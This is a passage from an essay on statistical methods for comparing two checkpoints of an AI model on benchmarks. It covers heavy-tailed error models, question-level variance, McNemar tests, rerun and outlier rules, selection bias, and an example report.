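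However, these results concern questions, whose scores are bounded. None of the recommended methods includes a Student-t error model. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report statistics for fewer than 15 questions, and Arawjo leaves validating its intervals for repeated runs to future work.

*What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) modelled how poorly language models predict translations of the same sentences in up to 69 languages. One version of its statistical model replaced Gaussian errors with Laplace errors, whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's but lighter than a Student-t's. On Bible translations, the Laplace version gave more consistent results across subsets of the data than the Gaussian version. On proceedings of the European Parliament, the Gaussian version fitted best. The paper judged the versions by how well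 they predicted unseen sentences, which doesn't show whether their intervals had the right coverage.

### A Student-t model of classifier differences

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, did apply a Student-t distribution to differences between machine-learning systems. They compared two classifiers over many datasets, testing each repeatedly by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest). If δᵢ is the true accuracy difference on dataset i, their model is

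δᵢ ~ Student-t(ν, δ₀, σ₀)

results on dataset i ~ Gaussian with mean δᵢ

The Gaussian part also accounts for the correlation between cross-validation results, which arises because the training sets overlap. Any difference within one percentage point counts as practically zero, and the criterion for claiming an improvement is a probability above 95% that one classifier is better by more than one point on a new dataset.

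In one simulation, Corani and colleagues drew the true differences from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero and ran 500 comparisons for each of five numbers of datasets, from 10 to 50. The Wilcoxon test found a false difference about 5% of the time, as its guarantee for symmetric distributions implies, while the hierarchical model never found one. They attribute the model's result at least partly to the one-point zone, which makes a difference harder to claim regardless of the tails. They did not test a Gaussian model with the same zone, which would have separated the zone's effect from that of the tails.

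They also compared two classifiers on datasets generated from known formulas, where the differences did not follow a Student-t distribution. The true difference averaged 2 points in favor of one classifier. Over 200 repetitions with 36 datasets each, the Wilcoxon test detected this difference 28% of the time and the hierarchical model 27.5%. In the Cauchy simulations, the Wilcoxon test was more powerful when the true difference was slightly above one point.

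Even with 54 real datasets, the conclusion could depend on the prior for ν. For one pair of classifiers, the probability that the favoured one was better was 0.87 under one prior and 0.95 under another. An evaluator with a 95% threshold might announce an improvement under only the second prior.

*Is the Best Better?* (2020) later applied the same approach to natural language processing, and *Time for a change* (2016) explains it as an extension of an earlier test for a single dataset. In both versions, the heavy tails describe variation between datasets, while repeated results on one dataset have Gaussian errors. The model therefore gives less weight to an unusual benchmark, but not to a single bad run. An evaluator using it to compare checkpoints would need to give the runs Student-t errors too.

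The one-point zone can be used without a Student-t model. For example, evaluma combines it with a Bayesian signed-rank test that assumes no particular distribution shape. For two invented models with a 1.1-point gap over ten datasets, this gave a 60% probability that one was better, 38% that the other was, and 2% that they were practically equal. The ordinary Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.70.

### Error rates and precision in four cases

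*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* points out that real data rarely include two systems known to perform equally, because any two systems probably differ a little. We therefore have to get false-positive rates from theory or simulation. For the simple cases below, we can derive most of them directly.

The large-sample error of a Student-t fit follows from the influence of each run, ψ(z) = (ν + 1)z/(ν + z²). With σ now the fitted scale, the true standard error of the centre is

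(σ/√n) × √E[ψ²] / E[ψ′]

where E is the average over the actual distribution and ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. For the earlier mixture, in which 5% of differences have ten times the usual spread, ν = 4 gives a standard error of 1.09/√n, in units of the usual spread. The model itself would report about 1.12/√n, so its 95% interval covers the centre 95.6% of the time. The model is therefore slightly too cautious with these outliers, whereas it was slightly overconfident with Gaussian data.

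The Student-t method has almost the same precision as other robust methods. On the mixture, the standard error is 1.11/√n for a mean with an eighth of the data trimmed from each end and 1.12/√n for the Wilcoxon estimate, compared with 2.44/√n for the ordinary mean. Most of the gain comes from not using the ordinary mean, and the choice among the three robust methods changes the standard error by less than 3%.

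The percentages in the table are false-positive rates for a nominal 5% test, and the coverage of the matching interval is 100% minus that rate. They are for eight pairs except in the last column, and an asterisk marks a large-sample figure. Width is the large-sample width needed for exactly 95% coverage, relative to a t-interval on Gaussian data. The one-sided case tests a claim about the mean in the earlier example, where 95% of pairs show a gain of 1 point and the rest a loss of 19 points, so the true mean is zero. If the sample contains none of these losses and ordinary noise is 0.3 points, the t-interval is only about half a point wide and misses the true mean by a wide margin. The five-pair column assumes Gaussian noise. A dash means that neither a source nor a simple derivation gives the figure.

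| Method | Gaussian noise | Width | Symmetric outliers | Width | One-sided failures | Five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 5.0% | 1.00 | at most 5% | 2.44 | 66% | 5.0% |
| Sign test | 0.8% | 1.25 | 0.8% | 1.31 | 66% | 0% |
| Wilcoxon | 3.9% | 1.02 | 3.9% | 1.12 | 66% | 0% |
| Sign-flip test | 4.7% | 1.00 | 4.7% | 2.44 | 66% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 5%* | 1.04 | 5%* | 1.11 | 94% | – |
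| Bootstrap | about 11% | 1.00 | – | 2.44 | 67% | about 15% |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 7%* | 1.06 | 4%* | 1.09 | at least 94% | – |
| Student-t with sign flips | 4.7% | 1.06 | 4.7% | 1.09 | about 94% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column mean that the test can never reject, so its 95% interval has no finite limits. The range from the smallest to the largest of five differences covers the centre 93.75% of the time. With Gaussian noise, that range and the 95% t-interval have almost exactly the same average width, 2.33 standard deviations.

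## Is the trouble heavy tails, or the wrong model of the variance?

Unfounded claims of improvement often come from using the wrong model of the variance, even when no run is an outlier. Analysing only run averages ignores the variance due to the choice of benchmark questions, and replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution doesn't correct this. Models of individual questions account for that variance, but current ones assume that failures within a run are independent, so a fault that spoils a whole run can distort their results more than those of a t-test.

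### Variance between questions and within them

Let pᵢ again be the chance that a checkpoint solves question i in any one run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score averaged over R runs of N questions as

Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

Here σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ between questions, and μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a question. Adding questions reduces both parts.

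To measure the two parts, Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site that judges programming exercises automatically. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, for 15,840 attempts in all. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% under the more detailed prompt, they calculated three 95% intervals:

| What the interval is for | Variance | Width in points |
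|---|---|---|
| The score on these 99 problems | μ_w/(NR) | 4.1 |
| Neither (all 495 attempts pooled as if independent) | p(1 − p)/(NR) | 8.6 |
| The score on new problems of the same kind | (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N | 18.2 |

Pooling treats the score as an ordinary proportion with 495 observations. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. In simulated data based on three of the models, it contained the true score on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

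Zhou and colleagues then compared adjacent models on the leaderboard, resampling the same problems for every model. They could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level. Adjacent models are the hardest to separate, and 99 problems is a small benchmark, so the same result wouldn't hold for all pairs or benchmarks.

A t-test or Student-t fit on GPT-4.1's five run scores uses only the spread between runs, so its interval corresponds to the first one in the table, not the third.

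Even unlimited runs would shrink the 95% interval for the median model's own score on new problems by only 14%, because about 80% of the problems were solved in all five runs or in none. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs per problem is the best use of a budget only when adding a verified problem costs as much as about 88 attempts. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repeated runs would probably be more useful at higher temperatures.

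### The same split for a difference

When two checkpoints answer the same questions, the between-question part depends on how much the *gap* between them varies from question to question. If σ_δ² is the variance of that gap, and each checkpoint has its own μ_w, then

Var(difference) = (σ_δ² + (μ_new + μ_old)/R) / N

Suppose both checkpoints have a μ_w of 0.055, about the same as GPT-4.1's, and σ_δ is 0.2 (an invented value). With 99 questions and five runs each, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 2.0 points and the runs contribute 1.5. If the checkpoints are equally good on problems of this kind in general, a t-test on the five run differences will be significant about 17% of the time, and with 20 runs about 47% of the time.

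All the noise in this example is Gaussian. More runs make things worse because they measure the gap on these 99 questions more precisely, and that gap is partly due to chance. A Student-t model of the run differences would have the same problem.

Wang measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the noise from repeated answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found for single scores, because most of the between-question variance cancels when we subtract one model's score from the other's. In the example above, using unlimited runs instead of one run each would cut the variance of the difference by a factor of 3.75, but the variance of GPT-4.1's own score by a factor of only 1.29. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, Wang found that the main source of noise changed with temperature,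 from the choice of questions at 0.2 to repeated answers at 0.8.

Pairing and averaging could help a lot when checkpoints are closely related. Wang compared two training methods that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-Bench-Verified. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from a single run's answers, so averaging five runs would roughly halve the total. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level, while a paired comparison of averaged runs needs 2 to 4 points.

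Results for individual questions also give a much better estimate of the run-to-run noise. In Wang's example, a model gives random answers to 100 questions in each of five runs. We can estimate the variance of a run's score from the five scores alone, or we can measure the variance within each question and add these variances up. The first estimate is typically off by about 70%, and the second by about 3%.

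### Counting the questions that changed

McNemar's test, published in 1947, is the simplest way to compare two checkpoints question by question. It ignores every question that both checkpoints got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number of questions that only the older checkpoint solved and c the number that only the newer one solved. McNemar's test is a sign test on these b + c questions. If the checkpoints are equally good, b and c behave like the numbers of heads and tails in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

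Suppose the newer checkpoint solves 15 questions on a 500-question benchmark that the older one failed, and fails 5 that the older one solved. The gap is (15 − 5)/500, or 2 points. The chance of at least 15 heads in 20 fair coin tosses is 2.1%, so the two-sided p-value is 0.04. If the newer checkpoint had instead gained 55 questions and lost 45, the gap would still be 2 points, but the p-value would be 0.37. You can't tell these cases apart from the two average scores alone.

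Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use a one-sided version to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They ran variants of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. Every comparison in the table is with the original model.

| Variant | Questions lost | Questions gained | Drop in points | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
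| Original model, run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and its stored values | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The two 8-bit variants changed almost the same number of answers, but only one got significantly worse. The rerun changed 331 answers even at temperature zero. A drop of 0.79 points would be easy to dismiss as noise without the question-level counts.

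Kübler and colleagues warn against treating reruns as independent in this test, and give the limiting case of a deterministic model. Suppose 20 questions changed, 12 for the better and 8 for the worse, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.25. If the evaluator runs the benchmark ten times and gets identical answers, pooling the runs raises the counts to 120 and 80 and lowers the p-value to 0.003, even though the reruns added no information.

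They average each question's score over its runs, take the difference between the two models, and apply a sign-flip test to the N question differences. They used this on GPT-OSS 20B, with 24 answers per question. Cutting the model's context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 7 points, which was clearly significant. An 8-bit cache lowered it by 0.16 points, which was not significant (p = 0.39).

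Sign and rank tests are useless with five pairs of runs because their smallest possible p-value is too large. Analyzing differences by question also removes this obstacle, since five runs of a 500-question benchmark give five run differences but 500 question differences.

### When there are too few questions

Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which needs enough questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how many are enough. They drew a model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1 and simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also did badly.

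The usual interval fails most obviously when a model gets everything right. With 20 correct answers out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior runs from about 84% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, a standard non-Bayesian alternative, has nearly the same lower end.

Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals had good coverage in every setting, including paired comparisons and grouped questions. Their main simulations favour these intervals because the true accuracies came from the uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the truth at least as often as the usual intervals.

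The intervals are too narrow because the Gaussian is a poor approximation for a small number of answers, not because of outliers. Each answer scores 0 or 1, so no single score can be extreme. Fitting a Student-t model to these scores would make the problem worse, because its scale collapses when many values are identical.

### Repeated attempts at the same question

A hierarchical model estimates many related quantities together, so the data on each one affect the estimates of the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute for such models. One of its examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task for each setting. The hierarchical model expresses the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects for the AI model, the difficulty level, the amount of reasoning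 and the individual task. If a task has few results, the model pulls its estimate towards those for similar tasks.

Most GAIA tasks were solved every time or never. An ordinary binomial model treats attempts as independent coin tosses with a chance fixed by those effects, and it fitted the results poorly. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit from a beta-binomial model, which first draws the chance of success from a beta distribution and then tosses the coins. If the average chance is p, the number of successes in R attempts has variance

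R × p(1 − p) × (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same question. With ρ = 0 this is the binomial variance. The median ρ in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.74, so for five runs the last factor is about 4. Its square root is 2, which explains why the pooled intervals were half as wide as they should have been.

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek add this kind of extra variation, or overdispersion, to a Rasch model, which gives each AI agent an ability and each task a difficulty. One extra parameter controls how much the chance of success can differ from the chance predicted by ability and difficulty. Adding it markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The ranking of agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially understated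 the uncertainty. A leaderboard can therefore have the right order and still support false claims about neighbouring entries.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover software vulnerabilities first found by AI, reports a similar result. The beta-binomial version improved the predicted log-likelihood of new data by 155 (standard error 21). Letting some vulnerabilities separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others produced no detectable further improvement.

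A better fit doesn't guarantee calibrated intervals. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested calibration directly, though on repeated ratings by AI judges rather than benchmark runs. It used human labels to determine the true rate at which the judges accepted wrong answers. The binomial model's interval contained that rate in none of the 42 settings, while the beta-binomial model's interval contained it in 31. The beta-binomial intervals were much better but still too narrow, since they missed the true rate in about a quarter of settings.

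### A fault shared by a whole run

One checkpoint's results can be arranged in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each run. Results within a row are correlated because some questions are reliably easy for that checkpoint, and the beta-binomial model describes this correlation. A rate limit or an outage causes correlation within a column instead.

The beta-binomial model can't detect this, because it uses only the number of successes in each row. If one run crashes on 50 questions, we could move those 50 failures to randomly chosen runs without changing any row total, and the model would give the same result. The question-level estimate of run noise has the same weakness. Wang notes that it equals the variance of run scores only if the randomness acts independently on each question, which isn't true of, for example, training seeds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that changes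 in a provider's service would violate their model.

Such a fault can easily produce a false claim. Take two identical checkpoints that score 60% on 500 questions, with five runs each and a μ_w of 0.055. Suppose an outage spoils 10% of the questions in one of the older checkpoint's runs. That run loses about 6 points, so the newer checkpoint's average appears 1.2 points better. The standard error calculated from the question differences is about 0.7 points, so a nominal 5% test will give a false positive about 40% of the time.

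A t-test on the five run differences handles this case much better. The outage inflates the standard error, and t is typically about 0.9. Treating the run as the unit wastes information about ordinary noise but protects against faults that affect whole runs.

Evaluators who keep question-level results can check for shared faults by comparing the two estimates of run noise. With s² as the variance of the R run scores,

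Q = (R − 1) × s² / (μ_w/N)

should be close to R − 1 if failures are independent. This is Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether success rates differ between repeated trials. It is a sharper check than the ceiling of √(p(1 − p)/N) used earlier for the coding agents, because it allows for questions that the checkpoint always or never solves.

Zhou and colleagues calculated Q for their 14 models. If failures were independent, the total should have been about 56 for each prompt. It was 42.7 for one and 53.8 for the other, so the run scores varied no more than independent failures would allow. However, they sent all five runs of a model and prompt in a single batch, and the provider could process the requests in any order. An hour of server problems would probably have affected all five runs alike, so it would not have raised Q. The result is therefore weaker evidence about evaluations that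 do their runs one after another.

### Where a heavy-tailed term would go

A hierarchical model could cover both kinds of dependence by giving every run its own effect, u:

log-odds of success = checkpoint's ability + question's easiness + u

u ~ Student-t(ν, 0, τ)

Most runs would have a u near zero, but an occasional run could have a very large one. If u were Gaussian, a single bad run would inflate τ and make every run look unreliable, much as it inflates the standard error in a t-test. Heavy tails allow one run to have a large u without making the others look unreliable.

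None of the models described above has such a term. The group effects in HiBayES are all Gaussian, and it has no effect for individual runs, although Luettgau and colleagues mention comparing runs separated in time as a possible use. Adding a Student-t term to the framework would take only a few lines of code, but its calibration would need testing.

The term matters most on large benchmarks. If run effects add a variance of ω² to each run's score, the variance of an average over R runs becomes

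(σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N + ω²/R

and the last part doesn't shrink as N grows. Suppose ω is 1 point, μ_w is 0.055 and there are five runs. With 99 questions, independent failures contribute a standard error of about 1.05 points and run effects 0.45. With 10,000 questions, independent failures contribute only about 0.10 points, while run effects still contribute 0.45. An evaluator with a huge benchmark who ignores run effects could therefore be very confident and wrong.

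A big advantage of a run-level term over a Student-t model of the run averages is that the evaluator can use the question-level results to work out how much a run's score should vary. With 500 questions and a μ_w of 0.055, the expected standard deviation is about 1.05 points, so a 6-point loss is nearly six standard deviations, however few other runs there are. A Student-t model with ν = 4, fitted to only five averages, reaches its breakdown point with a single outlier. But five runs are still too few to estimate ν or τ well in the run-level model, so the evaluator would have to set them mostly from earlier runs.

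Log-odds may also be the wrong scale for a crash. If a crash spoils a random 10% of the questions, a question with a 99% chance of success falls to 89%, and its log-odds drop from 4.6 to 2.1. A question with a 50% chance falls to 45%, and its log-odds drop by only 0.2. No single value of u fits both. A more realistic model would multiply every chance of success by 1 − f, where f is the share of questions spoiled, usually zero and occasionally large.

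Crashes are recognisable under that model because they cause failures on questions that the checkpoint almost always solves. Zhou and colleagues' fitted beta-binomial for GPT-4.1 implies that, on a 500-question benchmark, the model would solve about 255 questions in all four of the other runs. A normal fifth run would fail about 7 of those, and a run with a 10% outage would fail about 31. The evaluator could then check the logs to find out whether the server or the checkpoint caused those failures, which a run average cannot show.

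## How should a comparison of two checkpoints be carried out and reported?

Before seeing any scores, an evaluator should decide what to estimate, how many runs to do, and which faults justify a rerun. The report should give the t-test and Student-t results side by side. If they disagree, the cause is usually one extreme run, and the evaluator should find out what happened in it.

### Choosing the estimand first

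The mean difference and the typical difference can have opposite signs when one checkpoint fails more often, so an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the scores can pick whichever favours the newer checkpoint. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends preregistration, which means writing and approving the experiments and a draft report before getting access to the model.

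The plan should also state whether the claim covers only the questions tested or new ones too, since a claim about new questions calls for a question-level test. NAAIMES advises tuning prompts on separate questions from those used for the final score. This matters even more in a comparison, because tuning prompts on the test questions for only one checkpoint gives that checkpoint an unfair advantage.

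### Matching the settings and interleaving the runs

Both checkpoints should be run with the same prompts, provider, time limits and memory. Anthropic found that computing resources alone could shift a score by 6 points, and advised scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Equal limits can still favour one checkpoint, so the report should state them. On one Terminal-Bench task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries and run out of memory under tight limits, while others implement the mathematics from scratch.

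Interleaving protects against conditions that change over time. Suppose scores drift upward by 0.2 points from each run to the next because the provider's servers are getting less busy. If an evaluator runs the older checkpoint 11 times and then the newer one 11 times, the drift alone gives the newer one a lead of 2.2 points. Alternating them, with the older one always first, cuts the lead to 0.2 points. Tossing a coin for the order within each pair removes the remaining lead on average.

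*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to speed up scientific programs, similarly alternates the original and modified versions of a program on the same machine when timing them. Anthropic also suggests spreading runs over several days.

### Logging every failure

Failed calls, timeouts and grader errors can all look like wrong answers in the final score, so the log should count them separately. They can be very common. About 27% of the Terminal-Bench trials that Buchanan and colleagues collected were infrastructure failures, which they removed before their analysis. They kept the trials that timed out and graded whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of these timed-out trials passed.

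Some faults don't produce an obvious error. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an outage of a simulated robot's vision service. The agent correctly answered that its vision was down, and the grader marked this as a failure. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had counted as failures 30 episodes that ended in connection errors.

Grading also adds noise. *Accelerate Bench* judged 173 finished programs from two agents twice more, and the verdict on correctness changed for ten of them. In seven cases, the program's numerical error was within the tolerance in one judgment and outside it in the other. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a standard deviation of 1.45 points when the same programs were judged again, compared with 2.48 points across three independent runs. An evaluator who saves every output can measure grading noise without running the model again.

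### Fixing the rerun rule in advance

In *Accelerate Bench*, a run gets no score if its cloud job disappears or the model's provider keeps returning errors. A new run replaces it, whatever the new score is. Failures that the agent causes do count, including wrong output, timeouts and running out of memory. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer systems, retries failures that happen before the agent starts work and scores everything after that, so an agent can't get a second attempt by breaking its own environment.

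Timeouts are harder to classify. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, reruns hard timeouts and empty answers but never a valid wrong answer. If a checkpoint times out on 10% of questions and would get half of those right on a second attempt, that rule raises its score by 5 percentage points compared with counting timeouts as failures. Either rule can be reasonable, but the evaluator has to choose one before knowing which checkpoint it helps.

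A comparison also needs a rule for scoring refusals and safety stops. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks. Counting those tasks as zero gave it 59.4%. Substituting another Claude model's results, as a rough stand-in for the provider's own fallback, would have given 65.2%. The difference of 5.8 points is nearly three times the size of a 2-point gain.

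The evaluator should apply the rule to both checkpoints, regardless of score. Suppose someone looks for faults only in the newer checkpoint's low-scoring runs and finds an excuse to rerun every one that falls more than a standard deviation below the checkpoint's expected score. With Gaussian noise, replacing those runs, which are 16% of the total, raises the average by 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.36 points if the standard deviation is 1.5, even though the checkpoint is no better.

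Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, distinguishes erroneous values from outliers, and a value can be either one without being the other. A run with a server fault needs replacing even if its score looks ordinary. With matched pairs, it is best to rerun the whole pair so that both runs take place under similar conditions.

If a run produced an output but the grading failed, the evaluator should grade the saved output again, as *DeliverBench* (2026) does, because generating a new answer would give the checkpoint a second attempt at the task. Some runs may never get a score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, reports the share of planned runs that it scored (2,062 of 2,073 in its additional experiments) and counts the unscored runs as unsuccessful in its paired analysis.

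### Why dropping outliers overstates the evidence

Suppose the differences are exactly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator drops any that are more than two sample standard deviations from the mean. In a large sample, this removes about 4.6% of them. The rest have a standard deviation of 0.88, so the evaluator reports a standard error of 0.90/√n. The true standard error is larger, at 1.10/√n, because the cut-offs move with the sample mean. If the mean is too high by chance, the rule drops more low values than high ones and pushes the mean up further. A nominal 5% test then gives false positives about 11% of the time.

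Skewed data can make this worse. According to Karch, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) found false-positive rates as high as 20% when they simulated psychological test scores in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*. Using the same cut-offs for both groups doesn't solve the problem. In one of Karch's simulations, the groups had equal means and skewed distributions, but one had four times the variance of the other. Dropping values more than three standard deviations from the overall mean produced false positives 61% of the time.

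Removing an obvious outlier does less harm, because the rule is then unlikely to remove an ordinary value by mistake. Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, simulated 19 ordinary points and one outlier. The usual 95% intervals kept their coverage after a very distant outlier was removed, but coverage fell when the outlier was closer. They correct the intervals by working out how the estimate behaves given which points the rule removed. This requires an explicit rule, so it can't correct for someone deleting whatever looks odd on a plot.

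Trying several outlier methods and keeping the most favourable result also raises the false-positive rate, as *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* found for reaction-time experiments.

### The truncated-likelihood test

Godmann, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2024), in *Truncating the Likelihood Allows Outlier Exclusion*, allow exclusion but change the model to account for it. If the evaluator keeps only values between a and b, the density of a kept value x becomes

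f(x) / P(a ≤ X ≤ b)

where f is the ordinary Gaussian density and the denominator is the probability that a value from the same Gaussian falls between the cut-offs. In the example above, an ordinary fit interprets the standard deviation of 0.88 as unusually consistent data. The truncated fit recovers the original value of 1, because cutting a Gaussian with that standard deviation at ±2 produces exactly this spread.

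The test averages over four statistical models, which combine equal or different means with equal or different variances. All four use truncated Gaussians, unlike the earlier method of Maier and colleagues, which includes Student-t errors. The test compares two independent groups, so matched differences would need a one-sample version. The calculation doesn't use the number of excluded runs or their scores, so the evaluator has to report them separately.

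The software can also exclude values automatically. Godmann and Bartoš, in *Truncated Bayesian Model-Averaged T-Test*, use a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations as an example and warn users not to remove outliers by hand first, because that would truncate the data twice. A cut-off of 2.5 sample standard deviations cannot exclude any value from a set of eight or fewer. For small sets of runs, a Student-t model is more practical because it needs no cut-off.

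### How many runs to plan

Suppose each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the evaluator wants 80% power to detect a true gain of 2 points at the 5% level. If the two runs in a pair vary independently, the variance of their difference is 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. For Gaussian noise with a known variance, the number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.5 / 2² ≈ 8.8

This rounds up to nine, the figure Bjarnason and colleagues give for each agent. A t-test has to estimate the variance from the same data, so it needs 11 pairs. With five pairs, the t-test would have only about 36% power.

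If the differences follow the earlier mixture, in which 5% have ten times the spread of the rest, the t-test needs about 55 pairs. With the original 11, its power is a little under 60%. The Student-t figures below are based on the large-sample standard errors from the comparison of robust methods, with two pairs added as a rough allowance for small samples.

| Noise in the differences | Pairs for the t-test | Pairs for Student-t, ν = 4 |
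|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11 | about 12 |
| 5% with ten times the spread | about 55 | about 13 |

Thirteen pairs is therefore a reasonable number to plan for when the claim is about the typical difference. Smaller gains take many more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs per agent even with Gaussian noise. The evaluator should also fix the number of pairs in advance, because testing after every pair and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely.

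### Reporting the t-test and the Student-t model together

Suppose 13 matched pairs on a 500-task benchmark give these invented differences, in percentage points:

2.4, 0.6, 3.8, 1.6, 4.6, 0.4, 2.2, 5.2, 1.0, 3.0, −1.2, 2.8, −12.0

The table shows the t-test and Student-t fits for three values of ν. All intervals use 2.179, the t-test's multiplier for 13 differences, which is only approximate for the Student-t fits.

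| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight of the −12.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 1.1 | 1.20 | −1.5 to 3.7 | 1 |
| Student-t, ν = 30 | 1.4 | 1.05 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 0.71 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.7 to 3.5 | 0.09 |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 1.1 to 3.3 | 0.02 |

These three values of ν cover the range from nearly Gaussian to Cauchy. If all four rows agreed, the evaluator could report in one sentence that the choice of error model doesn't matter, but here the conclusion depends on how much weight the last pair gets. The Wilcoxon test only just supports an improvement (p = 0.048).

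The evaluator should next read the logs for the extreme pair. If they show a fault the rerun rule covers, the evaluator should rerun the pair and check every other pair for the same fault. If the checkpoint itself caused the loss, the loss is part of its performance and should be included in any claim about the mean. If the cause is a fault nobody anticipated, it is safest to keep the pair, report both results and add the fault to the rule for next time.

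### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Developers often evaluate many checkpoints and announce the best one. Even if all of them are equally good, the top score will be too high, because the winner is usually a checkpoint that scored well by chance. With ten equally good checkpoints and independent Gaussian errors, the top score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. That is 2.3 points for single runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 0.64 points for averages of 13 runs. If the older checkpoint is as good as the ten, a comparison with the winner will show a significant improvement about 14% of the time instead of 2.5%.

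Modelling the errors as Student-t doesn't remove this bias. A fitted centre also has a standard error, so the highest of ten fitted centres is still too high on average. With Gaussian noise and ν = 4, the excess is about 0.68 points for 13 runs, slightly more than for the mean. When outliers are common, the Student-t model reduces the excess because its estimates are more precise.

The usual remedy for selection bias is to run the winner and the older checkpoint again and use only the new scores. But if developers had picked the older checkpoint as the best of several, its score is probably too high, which makes an update look worse than it is. For this case, Chen and Li (2026) prove in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that a one-sided McNemar test can safely reuse the older checkpoint's answers, provided the developers fixed the recipe for the update before seeing those answers. Reuse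 can as much as double the number of question pairs for the same number of new evaluations.

New runs on the same questions remove luck in the runs but not luck in the choice of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of the choice of questions by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks and ranking all the models again. It measures how far the winner's score on each draw exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark, then scales the result to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, it estimates that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, which is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in its top score during 2025. This bias affects claims about new tasks, but not claims about the benchmark's own questions.

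### A model report

A report on the invented comparison could read:

> We compared checkpoint B with the older checkpoint A on 500 coding tasks. Before the first run, we chose the typical difference on these tasks as the estimand and a Student-t model with ν = 4 as the main analysis, and we set the number of matched pairs at 13, which gives about 80% power to detect a 2-point gain. B was the best of ten candidates in earlier runs, which we did not reuse. Both checkpoints had the same prompts, limits and provider, and we randomized the order within each pair. Three pairs met our rule for server faults. We reran them without looking at their scores, and we have published the logs of all 32 runs. B's typical gain was 2.1 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.5), or 2.2 with ν = 1 and 1.4 with ν = 30. A t-test gave a mean gain of 1.1 points (−1.5 to 3.7), so we do not claim that B's average is higher.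 The results differ because of one pair with a difference of −12 points, in which the provider cut off 114 of B's answers. Our rule did not cover this fault, so we kept the pair. Our claim of a typical gain applies only to these 500 tasks.
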